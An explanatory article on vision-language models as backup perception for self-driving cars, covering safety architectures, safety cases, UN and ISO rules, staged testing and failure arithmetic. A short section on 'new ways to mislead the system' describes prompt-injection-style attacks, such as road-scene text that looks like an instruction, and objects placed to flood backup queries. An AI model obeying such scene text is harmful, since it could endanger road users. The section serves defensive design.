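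But the VLMs needed fine-tuning to perform that well. Without it, they recognised only 1 to 31 percent of the traffic signs and chose the right steering direction in 21 to 51 percent of images. They detected vehicles with 61 to 92 percent accuracy, but did poorly in darkness, in rain and at long range, which are among the conditions most likely to make the primary stack uncertain. Fine-tuning can also make a model less general. In DriveBench, a VLM called Dolphins, fine-tuned mainly on one driving dataset, did much worse than most of the general models on questions from another dataset.

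All three attacks come from earlier research on fooling specialised networks, so the results don't show how well the VLMs would withstand a pattern designed to fool them. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also propose running the VLM continuously alongside the perception system. A VLM triggered only by uncertainty would not help if the attack caused the perception system to make a confident mistake.

VLMs can also recognise danger without a fixed list of objects. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to score camera images by how closely they matched phrases such as "hazard on the road", minus how closely they matched "normal driving scene". They tested this on about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards, including deer and falling objects, and on ordinary driving footage. They report that the score gives a fast warning for a wide range of hazards. But they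 tuned the thresholds on the same hazard videos, so the method may do worse on new ones.

When Greer and colleagues gave a planner CLIP-style embeddings of the whole scene, its trajectories did not become more accurate. This result and the tests on the autonomous vessel suggest that these models can recognise a danger more easily than they can work out where to go. Both are consistent with using the backup model to check whether something is wrong and leaving the route to the planner.

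### New ways to mislead the system

A backup VLM also gives attackers another way to cause errors, because it reads text. The words on a poster or sticker might name the wrong object or look like an instruction, which can change the VLM's answer but would not affect a detector that only draws boxes. The system can't ignore all text, because a VLM is supposed to understand road signs and notices at roadworks. A designer can limit the damage by accepting only answers from a fixed list and by not letting text in the scene override a hazard that another sensor still detects.

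An attacker could also try to provoke needless calls. A strange but harmless object beside a busy road might make the primary stack of every passing vehicle uncertain, so that each one slows down and queries the backup. If the backup is shared, these calls can delay responses to vehicles elsewhere. In the earlier queueing example, another 70 requests a minute would use up the pool's remaining capacity.

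Checking whether an answer would change the vehicle's path, as Chen and colleagues do, would filter out some of these calls. A fleet could also reuse one answer about an object for all its vehicles, but then a wrong answer would affect them all. A cap on calls from one location would protect the rest of the fleet, but it could also block a genuine request from a vehicle near the object.

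## The safety argument for and against

A backup model that sometimes answers wrongly can still make a vehicle safer, but its developer has to show that it does. Engineers have built safe systems around unreliable parts for decades. The best-known method also uses a rule to switch between two components, but it switches in the opposite direction.

### Simplex in reverse

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, runs the machine most of the time. A simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have proved safe, serves as the backup. Decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller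 used control laws from the older 747.

For a machine with roughly linear dynamics, the recoverable states form an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx ≤ 1,

where x is the machine's distance from its target state and P is a matrix that engineers compute from the simple controller. Inside the ellipsoid, the simple controller can always bring the machine back without breaking a limit.

Suppose the simple controller in a car only brakes, at 6 m/s². At 20 metres per second the car needs 33 metres to stop, so the switching logic has to hand over control while the nearest obstacle is still about 35 metres away. Until then the complex controller can drive the car in any way, however badly its developers trained it, so they have to verify only the brakes and the switching logic. Engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*.

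A vision-language model (VLM) backup reverses the usual safety design, in which the more thoroughly tested component serves as the backup. The smaller, better-tested network handles ordinary scenes, and the hardest inputs go to a model with billions of parameters, the hardest component to verify. If the vehicle acts on the VLM's answer, its safety in those scenes depends on the VLM.

Swapping the two components would not solve the problem, because Simplex requires the decision logic to have accurate information about the machine's state. In the car, that means the distance to the obstacle, which comes from perception. If the detector misses a trash can, the logic receives a reading of 100 metres of clear road and never hands over control. A perception system needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the detector.

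Choosing that source involves a trade-off. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, apply ideas from robotics to conversational systems and find that safeguards tend to offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement with limited scope. A VLM can produce an answer about almost any scene, but with no guarantee that the answer is correct. A rule to brake for anything solid in the lane is much easier to verify, but it doesn't help a vehicle interpret a police officer's hand signals.

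### A fallback that uses no AI

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that uses a narrow, verifiable backup. Several neural networks perceive the scene in normal driving. When a monitor detects something unfamiliar, the car is meant to switch to a method that groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, within fixed size limits. A rectangle counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

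The design has two monitors. The first compares the objects that the different networks report, but only inside a zone whose size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car doesn't raise an alarm. The second triggers the switch to the geometric path. It uses a neural network to check the camera image for anything that differs from the training data, so it can miss an unfamiliar object just as the trigger for a VLM can, even though the geometric path itself doesn't use AI.

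Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. When they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path, the camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop. It also stopped for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data. After they retrained the system on that recording, the monitor classified the scene as familiar.

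These are demonstrations without error rates, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the geometric path. The design relies on a majority vote among networks, and the test car had only two, so the monitor could detect a disagreement but not settle it.

The geometric path's main advantage is that engineers can state in advance what it will miss, such as objects below a certain height or beyond a certain range. It would give poor labels in some of the cases that matter most, such as a person lying on the road, who is a bad match for an upright cylinder. But the car can stop without the right label, as long as it detects something solid ahead. The VLM is more useful for deciding what to do next, once the car has slowed down and there is time to check whether it can drive round the object. A vehicle could use both, though neither Aslam and colleagues nor the developers of the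 VLM backups described earlier have tested that combination.

### Checking what the backup proposes

A developer can also restore Simplex's original order by treating the VLM as one more complex component and putting a check after it. The check only has to determine whether an action is acceptable, whichever model proposed it.

Waymo's cars have a check of this kind, a separate validation layer that examines every trajectory the driving system proposes and blocks any that breaks a physical limit or risks a collision. The layer also checks compliance with traffic laws. Waymo calls it independent, but it also uses AI, drawing on reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not a simple, verified controller of the kind Sha described. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or misses a bad one.

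A trajectory check also catches only some kinds of error. It can reject a path through a parked van however the VLM classifies the van. But if the VLM fails to recognise a burning car, the lane beside the car may still be clear and legal to use, so a path along it would pass unless the validation layer detected the fire independently.

The opposite approach is to keep the VLM away from the path and let it influence only the limits. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which a VLM uses the front camera image to label the road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and lighting strength every two seconds. Software rejects any reply that is in the wrong format or uses an unlisted label. A table then converts the labels into a friction coefficient μ and a visibility score o between 0 and 1.

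These numbers set a *safety envelope*, the range of steering and braking that the controller may use. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so the envelope requires

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y the sideways acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. The envelope also sets a minimum gap to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α.

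The first three terms are the distance the car covers if it accelerates at ā throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at b, which can't exceed μg. The fourth term subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front, which travels at v_L and brakes at b_L. All but the last term follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for keeping a safe distance. The last term adds room when visibility is poor, with d₀, τ and α as constants. A conventional controller runs twenty times a second to keep the car within these limits and never waits for the VLM.

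In the CARLA simulator, the car in front braked hard to a stop on dry, wet and snowy roads. The full system succeeded in all 54 runs. A version with the same envelope but settings fixed for a dry road in clear weather succeeded in 82 percent of runs overall and 50 percent of those on snow. With no car ahead, the full system completed all 18 runs on snow and the fixed version completed 6.

If the VLM kept reporting a snowy road as dry, the full system would use the same friction value as the fixed version and would probably slide off the road about as often. The simulated snow had a friction coefficient of 0.2 and the dry road 0.8, so at 50 km/h the car needs 49 metres to brake on snow, while the envelope for a dry road allows 12. The safety model guarantees that the car stays within the envelope, but a wrong label can make the envelope itself unsafe.

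In this experiment, the VLM (Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters) labeled images very accurately only after fine-tuning. Before that, it correctly labeled the road surface in 84 percent of test images, the weather in 57 percent, and all four categories in 43 percent. Fine-tuning on about 8,400 images raised the share with all four labels correct to 98 percent. The training and test images came from the same simulator and showed the same few conditions. Black ice and loose gravel aren't among the available labels, so the VLM would have to mislabel them.

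VLM-CASE runs its VLM continuously, but a backup triggered by uncertainty could use the same interface. The interface limits the damage from most kinds of wrong answer, because the VLM can't invent a path or clear an obstacle. A developer could also compare the friction value with the grip the car measures from wheel slip. That measurement covers only the road already under the tyres, so it would correct an error late, but before the next bend.

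### What speaks for a backup

The main argument for a VLM is its broader knowledge. For example, lidar geometry alone can't show that cones across a car's lane imply a detour. An opponent can reply that broad knowledge doesn't ensure accurate answers, and the 57 percent accuracy on weather supports this. But the VLM should be compared with what the vehicle would do without it. Accuracy of 57 percent is poor for sensing weather, but it would be useful for naming objects that the detector has no class for, provided that a wrong name couldn't do much harm.

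A VLM learns from different data than the detector, so it should fail on different inputs. Aircraft designers use the same principle when they have separate teams write redundant software. It is uncertain how far this principle holds for a VLM and a detector, given the shared errors measured in ORION.

A backup model could also prevent some needless stops, for example by recognising that an obstacle is an empty bag and letting the car drive on. Stopped cars can be a hazard, as they were during the San Francisco blackout.

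Supporters also argue that a backup can't reduce safety if it can only add caution. This is a good argument, but a developer can't combine it with the argument about needless stops, because a backup that can release a stopped car might do so in front of a person. The developer has to decide which benefit to claim for each kind of decision, and the two claims need very different evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the backup restart a stationary car at walking pace when lidar shows a clear path.

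Added caution can also cause harm. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes hard for a false alarm while another follows one second, or 28 metres, behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they need a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car instead slows at 1.3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 1.5 metres before the second driver reacts.

Whether the backup improves safety depends on how often it is wrong. If it brakes hard 1,000 times without reason for each collision it prevents, and one in 500 of those times leads to a rear-end collision, it causes two collisions for every one it prevents. The collisions may differ in severity, since hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than damaging a bumper, but a developer has to measure both those it causes and those it prevents. It is safer to let the backup slow the vehicle gently on its own and to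 require confirmation from a second sensor before hard braking, though even gentle slowing can block a junction or leave a car stopped in a tunnel.

### What speaks against it

The most serious objection is that the backup is never called when the primary stack is confident but wrong. Triggers that don't depend on the primary stack's confidence catch only some of these mistakes. Sending a small random sample of confident inputs to the VLM can catch a few more in time, but it is more useful for estimating how many the trigger misses. If the estimate is high, an always-on design may be best.

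Shared errors weaken the argument for the backup but do not defeat it. A VLM that fails on 40 percent of the primary stack's errors still corrects the other 60 percent, if those cases are sent to it. However, a developer who assumes the two systems fail independently could claim far more protection than the backup provides.

Critics can also point out that a backup is rarely used, so its faults may stay hidden until an emergency. A supplier may have changed the model, or a software update may have broken the code that reads its answers. Emergency generators have the same problem, and the remedy for both is to run them regularly when nothing depends on them. A vehicle can send the model test images with known answers, and engineers can replay recorded drives. A fleet of 3,000 cars making two calls each per day would also produce 6,000 real examples a day. These tests show whether the backup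 works and how often it is right, but few of them will resemble the rare scenes for which the developer installed it.

The last objection is that developers may accept a weaker detector, or postpone an expensive fix, because they know a VLM will catch errors. There is no direct evidence that this happens with VLM backups, but regulators already worry about something similar in drivers. They warn in the UN rule on driver assistance (EUR-Lex text) that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. Developers can guard against relying too much on the backup by requiring the primary stack to meet its safety target with the backup switched off, and by recording each correction as a failure of the primary stack. Aslam and colleagues' design already does part of this by saving the sensor data from every alarm for retraining.

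### The redundancy arithmetic

Suppose the primary stack and the backup each fail on 1 percent of inputs, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. If the backup instead has a 40 percent chance of failing when the primary stack has failed, the rate is 0.01 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. That is 40 times worse than with independent failures, but still 2.5 times better than the primary stack alone. The backup fails on 1 percent of all inputs in both cases, so you can't tell the two cases apart from its average accuracy.

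This assumes that every failure of the primary stack triggers a call. Let p be the primary stack's failure rate, m the share of its failures that never trigger a call, and c the chance that the backup fails on one that does. The system's failure rate is then

p × [m + (1 − m) × c].

With p at 1 percent, the results are:

| Failures that never trigger a call | Backup fails on 1% of the rest | Backup fails on 40% of the rest |
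|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 10% | 1 in 917 | 1 in 217 |
| 30% | 1 in 326 | 1 in 172 |
| 50% | 1 in 198 | 1 in 143 |

If even a tenth of the failures never trigger a call, a perfect backup can't bring the rate below 1 in 1,000. At that point, a developer who wants a safer system should usually improve the trigger or the primary stack before upgrading the VLM. Chen and colleagues' detector failed to flag 39 percent of the unfamiliar objects in their test, so the lower rows of the table are plausible.

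The formula also omits cases where the backup replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the trigger sends the backup 5 percent of the inputs that the primary stack got right, the backup is wrong on 2 percent of them, and the system always accepts its answer. This adds about 1 failure per 1,000 inputs. With 30 percent of failures never triggering a call and a 40 percent chance of shared failure, the total failure rate rises from 1 in 172 to 1 in 147. If the backup can only add caution, the extra errors cause needless slowing instead.

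These rates are per input, and the developer chooses what counts as an input. Counting each camera frame would be misleading. At ten frames a second, a 1 percent failure rate would mean an error every ten seconds, but the system would correct most of these on the next frame. It makes more sense to count each encounter with a hazard and measure how often the vehicle fails to respond correctly.

### A safety case, claim by claim

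A *safety case* is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes how to build one. Developers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for that component. The case needs approval before the vehicle goes into service, and the developer has to keep it up to date afterwards.

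The safety argument depends on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the developer says the system can drive. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. Even with adequate data, a network may fail to learn a sign because of choices made in training.

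A backup should respond differently depending on why perception is unreliable. If the vehicle is outside its operating domain, the guarantees in the safety case no longer apply, so it should normally begin a fallback manoeuvre, however confident the vision-language model's (VLM's) answer is. A VLM seems best suited to identifying a rare European sign. A sign that the perception system failed to learn in training is harder to handle, because its image resembles the training data and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images may not flag it.

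To make the argument about the VLM's answers, a developer can adapt a template from *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026). The template is for driving models that take spoken or written instructions from passengers, such as an order to reverse. Yu and colleagues list nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and work out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. The developer then argues that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues applied the template to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator.

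In a backup design, the VLM's answer takes the place of the passenger's instruction. "The lane is clear" is a dangerous answer at an intersection if a cyclist is crossing, and the developer has to show what would stop the car from acting on it. The argument about accepting safe answers matters too, because a vehicle that rejected every answer would gain nothing from the backup. But Yu and colleagues' template has nothing on triggers or delays, since a passenger's instruction doesn't depend on the primary stack's confidence. A safety case for a perception backup therefore needs further claims:

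| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The primary stack meets its own target without help | Results with the backup switched off | The target is met only when the backup is running |
| The trigger fires on a stated share of dangerous errors | Known errors that played no part in setting the threshold | Many confident mistakes in a random sample |
| The vehicle stays safe until an answer or a timeout | A controller proof or tests, and delays measured at peak load | An answer that comes late and leaves no safe option |
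| The backup is accurate on the inputs it receives | Accuracy on triggered inputs, by condition, and the rate of shared errors | Good average results but poor ones in fog or at night |
| A wrong answer causes only limited harm | Tests that feed in deliberately wrong answers | A wrong answer that clears a real hazard |
| Added caution prevents more harm than it causes | Rates of needless braking, stops and blocked roads | More collisions from behind than collisions avoided |
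| The other claims remain true in service | Monitoring, records of model versions, and a rule for switching the backup off | A model update without new tests |

The claims about the trigger and the backup's accuracy are the hardest to support, because the evidence must include many examples of the primary stack failing, and a good primary stack rarely fails. AESOP's theorem can support the claim about waiting if its assumptions hold.

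A developer can avoid the two hardest claims by giving the backup no credit in the safety case. The developer then argues that the vehicle is safe enough without the VLM, that the VLM can only add caution, and that this caution does little harm. This is far easier to defend than a case that relies on the VLM to reduce failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250. But it works only if the primary stack is already good enough, so that the backup improves a vehicle that is safe without it.

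### What the standards and UN rules require

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's performance or specification is inadequate, such as when a detector works as designed but still misses a trash can. Under ISO 21448, developers look for known and unknown hazardous scenarios and have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A VLM backup could count as a way to reduce that risk, but its own errors need the same analysis.

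Aslam and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume complete, well-defined requirements, which nobody can write for a network that has to recognise pedestrians in every posture. The criticism applies more to ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 deals explicitly with incomplete specifications and unknown scenarios, though it gives developers little detail on how to argue that a neural network is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, partly fills this gap for road vehicles with guidance on safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring for AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

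UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, is built around the safety case. It lists what the case must address and requires developers to track measurements that would show when a claim has stopped being true. For a backup, these could include the query rate, the share of late answers and the number of confident mistakes in the random sample. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no design. Manufacturers generally follow all these standards voluntarily, unless a law or contract makes them binding.

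The United Nations rules can be binding. UN Regulation No. 157, which already applies to automated lane keeping, requires an active system to "manage all situations including failures", according to the text on MarkLines. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved much broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The new rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, such as the United States, can choose to adopt.

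The binding version, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Guidance on how to apply it was still on the forum's agenda in November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The new UN rules on automated driving require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the rules are technology-neutral, and approval depends on a safety case supported by simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report safety incidents. The rules therefore don't forbid a VLM backup, but it strengthens the safety case only as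 far as the evidence supports it.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules define an automated driving system as the "collective hardware and software" that performs the whole driving task. A VLM that helps to identify obstacles would seem to fit that definition even if it runs on a distant server, so the manufacturer would have to account for the server, the network and any change to the model. The rules also require that a vehicle be able to bring itself to a safe, controlled state if the person who should take over doesn't respond.

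The manufacturer has to test such fallbacks too. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, which sells testing software, cites a paragraph that requires the chosen scenarios to include some where the system needs to start a fallback response. For a vehicle with a VLM backup, those should include a call to the VLM that gets no answer and one that gets a wrong answer.

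## Testing the combined system

A system that combines a detector and a VLM can fail even if both pass their own tests, because its results also depend on the trigger, the delay and the override rule. Tests on public roads cover all of these, but they expose people to the failures that the developer is looking for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that most of the evidence for a robot's safety has to come from offline tests, combined statistically with a limited number of real trials.

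A developer also has to decide which results would stop the project. The new UN rules on automated driving don't settle this, because they rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is best to set the stopping criteria before testing begins, so that disappointing results can't influence them.

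### From recordings to the road

The cheapest test is to replay recorded drives. The developer runs the primary stack on them, sends the inputs flagged as uncertain to the VLM, and compares both models' answers with labels from human reviewers. This shows what share of known errors the trigger catches, how accurate the VLM is on the inputs it receives, and how often both models are wrong on the same input. The developer should set the trigger's threshold on one group of drives and measure the results on another, because frames from the same drive are too similar for a fair test.

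Replay can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had acted on the VLM's answer. If the VLM calls for braking, the recording continues as if the vehicle hadn't braked. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that each real drive has one recorded outcome, and the outcome of a different action is never available. The project should stop after replay if the combined system makes as many dangerous errors as the primary stack alone. If the trigger does no better than querying the VLM at random at the same rate, the developer needs a new trigger before going further.

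In a simulator, a developer can rerun the same scene with a different action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* does this in CARLA with three runs of each scene. The first uses the original driving, the second changes the driving, and the third keeps the changed driving but removes the hazard. For a backup model, a run without the hazard would show the downside of calling the model unnecessarily.

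The simulated traffic has to keep moving while the VLM prepares its answer. The delays should come from real measurements, including the longest ones, and some replies should be wrong or never arrive. Tests without delays can miss serious problems caused by slow answers. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) tested a slow model's advice to a simulated robot arm, but the simulator counted time in robot steps, so a slow answer did no harm. Bailo's Doom games ran in real time. In the versions where the player stuck to the reasoner's plans and the reasoner had some basic knowledge of the game, a typical plan took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the game frame that prompted it.

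Simulated images can also cause errors in the trigger and the VLM, as when AESOP's object detector misclassified simulated stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The UN rules require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reports. Testers can check the simulator by rebuilding some recorded drives in it and comparing how often the trigger fires on the recorded and simulated versions. The project should stop at this stage if a late or wrong answer can leave the vehicle without a safe option.

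In the third stage, *silent running*, the developer installs the whole system on vehicles, but the VLM's answers have no effect on the driving. The developer can then measure the query rate, the delays on mobile networks and the share of late answers under real conditions. The vehicles should also save a random sample of inputs on which the primary stack was confident, so that human reviewers can check them for mistakes. Saving one frame in 10,000 from a camera that takes ten a second gives 3.6 frames an hour to review.

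Silent running can rule the design out, though it still doesn't show how the VLM's answers would change the driving. The developer should stop the project if so many failures occur without triggering a call to the VLM that the system would miss its safety target even with a perfect backup. The developer should also stop if the servers can't keep up with the requests in a busy hour.

In the last stage, the VLM gets *limited authority*, first on a closed track and then on a few routes with a safety driver. Initially, it may only slow the vehicle gently. This stage shows how the vehicle responds to the VLM's answers and how other drivers respond to the vehicle. To measure what the answers add, a developer can randomly choose, in each triggered case, whether the vehicle uses the VLM's answer or only slows down, and then compare the outcomes.

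When a safety driver takes over, testers cannot see what the system would have done. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that sends the scene at the moment of takeover to a simulator and lets the driving system continue there. This can identify unnecessary takeovers, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

The developer should halt this stage if the VLM judges a real hazard to be safe even once, and find out why the safeguards didn't catch the error. The developer should also halt it if hard braking or near rear-end collisions increase. A lack of severe accidents is weak evidence of safety, because this stage covers too few hours for rare ones to appear.

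### Five systems to compare it with

At each stage, the developer should compare the triggered system with five simpler ones:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Primary stack alone | Whether the backup helps at all |
| VLM on every input | What the system gains or loses by calling the VLM selectively |
| Calls at random, at the same query rate | Whether the trigger picks better inputs than chance |
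| Calls at fixed intervals, at the same query rate | Whether reacting to the scene beats a timetable |
| Slowing or stopping when unsure, with the same trigger | Whether the VLM's answer adds anything to caution |

Systems with the same query rate can take different amounts of time to run. Zhang divides the time for one slow call, including any network delay and queueing, by the time for one fast step. For two models on the same graphics card, the ratio was 1.5 when the slow model replied in one sentence and 7.2 when it described the scene before giving a plan. It was about 1,000 for a robot that called its slow model over the internet. A baseline that runs the VLM on every input can't match the triggered system's query rate, so the developer should report the baseline's running time alongside its accuracy.

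The backup looks better than it is if the test leaves out a comparison with a vehicle that only slows down. A vehicle that calls a VLM usually also slows down while it waits, and slowing down prevents some accidents whatever the VLM answers. Suppose that in 1,000 triggered cases the primary stack alone would cause 50 dangerous events, a vehicle that only slows down would cause 18, and the system with the VLM would cause 15. The full system prevents 35 events, but slowing down accounts for 32 of them and the VLM's answers for 3.

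The VLM may still be worth having if it saves time. If the cautious car loses 20 seconds per case and the car with the VLM loses 8, the VLM's main benefit is saving 12 seconds per case, and the developer should present it as a way to reduce delays. Bailo's fixed "explore" command in Doom served the same purpose as this comparison.

### When a trigger beats a timetable

Zhang's paper gives the fullest account of when a trigger is better than calls at fixed intervals. It starts from the *value of intervention* (VoI), the expected improvement from consulting the slow model in state s:

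VoI(s) = E[Q*(s) − Q_f(s)]

Q_f is the value of continuing with the fast system alone, and Q* is the value after one correction from the slow model. The system should call the slow model when VoI exceeds the cost of the call, which is the earlier asking rule in different notation. Zhang splits VoI into the probability that the fast system needs correction and the average gain from a correction when it does. The triggers the paper reviews estimate only the probability.

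To find the best timetable, suppose the fast system gets into trouble with probability π at each step and stays in trouble until the next call. With one call every k steps, the average cost per step is approximately

C(k) = c/k + wπk/2,

where c is the cost of a call and w is the cost of each step spent in trouble. Frequent calls raise the first term and rare calls raise the second. The total is lowest at

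k* = √(2c / (wπ)).

If the penalty for a call is a tenth of the penalty for a step spent in trouble, and trouble starts about once in 500 steps, the best interval between calls is √(0.2/0.002) = 10 steps.

A trigger for calling the large model can outperform a fixed schedule only if trouble is more likely in some situations than in others, or leaves a sign that the system can detect. The calls must also take enough time or computation for the saving to matter. In FiS-VLA, a robot model with a fast and a slow part, one slow update takes 52 milliseconds and one fast action takes 55, so a fixed schedule of one update every four actions wastes little time.

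Zhang tested the first condition in a simple simulation, comparing a trigger with a fixed schedule that called the model on one step in four. The two made nearly the same number of calls. When every step was equally risky, the trigger's success rate was only 0.5 points higher, which Zhang attributes to its making slightly more calls. When a quarter of the steps were hard, it was 5.9 points higher. Zhang also replaced the trigger's uncertainty estimate with random numbers on some of the steps. The trigger kept most of its advantage when 30 percent of steps were affected, but had lost it by the time about 80 percent were.

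A VLM backup for a vehicle should easily meet the cost condition, because its calls are slow. Unfamiliar objects are also concentrated in a few moments of driving. It is uncertain whether the trigger can detect them.

### Using information from after the decision

A test can make a trigger look much better than it is by giving it information it wouldn't have in use. Zhang shows this with 929 recorded runs of RoboICL, a system in which a large language model controls a robot and a gate decides when to reuse an earlier plan. Of these, 443 failed. Zhang trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the timing of the slow calls, such as how far apart they were.

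With statistics from the whole run, the model's AUROC was 0.93. But failed runs lasted longer, averaging 70 slow calls compared with 39 in successful ones. The AUROC largely reflected this difference in length, which isn't known until a run ends. When Zhang limited the model to information from at most the first ten decisions, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Chance is 0.5, so the model's margin over chance fell from 0.43 to 0.12.

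A weak signal can still be useful. At one setting, a rule based on the permitted information skipped 38 percent of all calls, but only 28 percent of calls in runs that later failed. A fixed schedule that skipped 38 percent of all calls would skip the same share in the failed runs. However, the signal varied by task, and on tasks that tested memory its AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

The same mistake is easy to make with vehicles. A developer might give the trigger the total number of uncertain frames in each encounter, although the vehicle has to decide after the first few. A reviewer who labels the objects may still use the whole recording to work out what each one was, as long as the trigger's inputs stop at the moment of the decision.

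### Why good timing did not help a robot arm

In Zhang's main experiment, the fast model (OpenVLA-7B) moved a simulated arm according to a written instruction. The slow model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) looked at the scene and wrote a new instruction, which replaced the original until the next call. One version called the slow model every 25 steps, and another called it when the arm's hand had moved less than two centimetres in 15 steps. Zhang ran some versions on a second set of tasks, with a different slow model:

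| Version | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 52 of 90 (58%) | 48 of 100 |
| New instruction every 25 steps | 39 of 90 (43%) | 6 of 100 |
| New instruction when the arm stalls | 43 of 90 (48%) | – |
| New instruction at a stall, undone at the next stall | 54 of 90 (60%) | 48 of 100 |
| Slow model picks one of three movements at a stall | 56 of 90 (62%) | – |

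Zhang tested three more versions that rewrote instructions without undoing them. Together, the five versions of this kind succeeded in 43 percent of runs, compared with 58 percent for the fast model alone. On the first set of tasks, none of the differences between individual versions remained statistically significant after Zhang corrected for the number of comparisons. The result was much clearer on the second set, where the fast model alone succeeded in 43 runs that the version with new instructions failed, and the reverse happened once.

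The stall trigger found the difficult moments, making 55 percent of its calls on the three tasks with the lowest success rates, compared with 38 percent for the timetable. But a stall only shows that the arm needs help, and a new instruction often made things worse. On one task, the fast model succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, the timetable version in 2 and the stall version in 4. On another, though, both rewriting versions succeeded in 7 runs and the fast model in 5.

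Zhang describes this with a factor η, the share of a correction's value that carries through to the robot's movements. The real value of a call is η × VoI. If a plausible but wrong instruction leads the arm away from its target, η is negative, and no choice of timing can make the call worthwhile. A better trigger would have to predict whether a new instruction will help.

Undoing the new instructions removed the harm but added no clear benefit. When the slow model chose among three movements, it nearly always picked the third one listed. Shuffling their order made its choices effectively random, but the success rate stayed about the same. If this version helped at all, it was because there were several movements to choose from.

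These figures don't predict how well a perception backup would work, because correcting a label is different from rewriting an instruction. Even a correct label, such as "burning car", is useless if the planner has no response to it. A developer can check for this in simulation by giving the planner perfect answers without delay. If the driving doesn't improve, a better trigger or VLM won't help, and the developer should fix the planner first.

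A comparison also needs tasks that the fast system can sometimes complete. On a third set of tasks, Zhang's fast model and two rewriting versions failed in all 150 runs, so the test provided no evidence about the timing of calls to the large model.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the combined system handles n triggered cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

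p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a developer tests 300 cases and sees no failures, the results support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. With one failure, the developer would need about 474 cases to support the same claim.

The driving time depends on how often the trigger fires. The table assumes one triggered case every ten hours and a test fleet of 20 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day:

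| Claimed failure rate per triggered case | Clean cases needed | Driving hours | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 300 | 2 days |
| Below 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 19 days |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 6 months |
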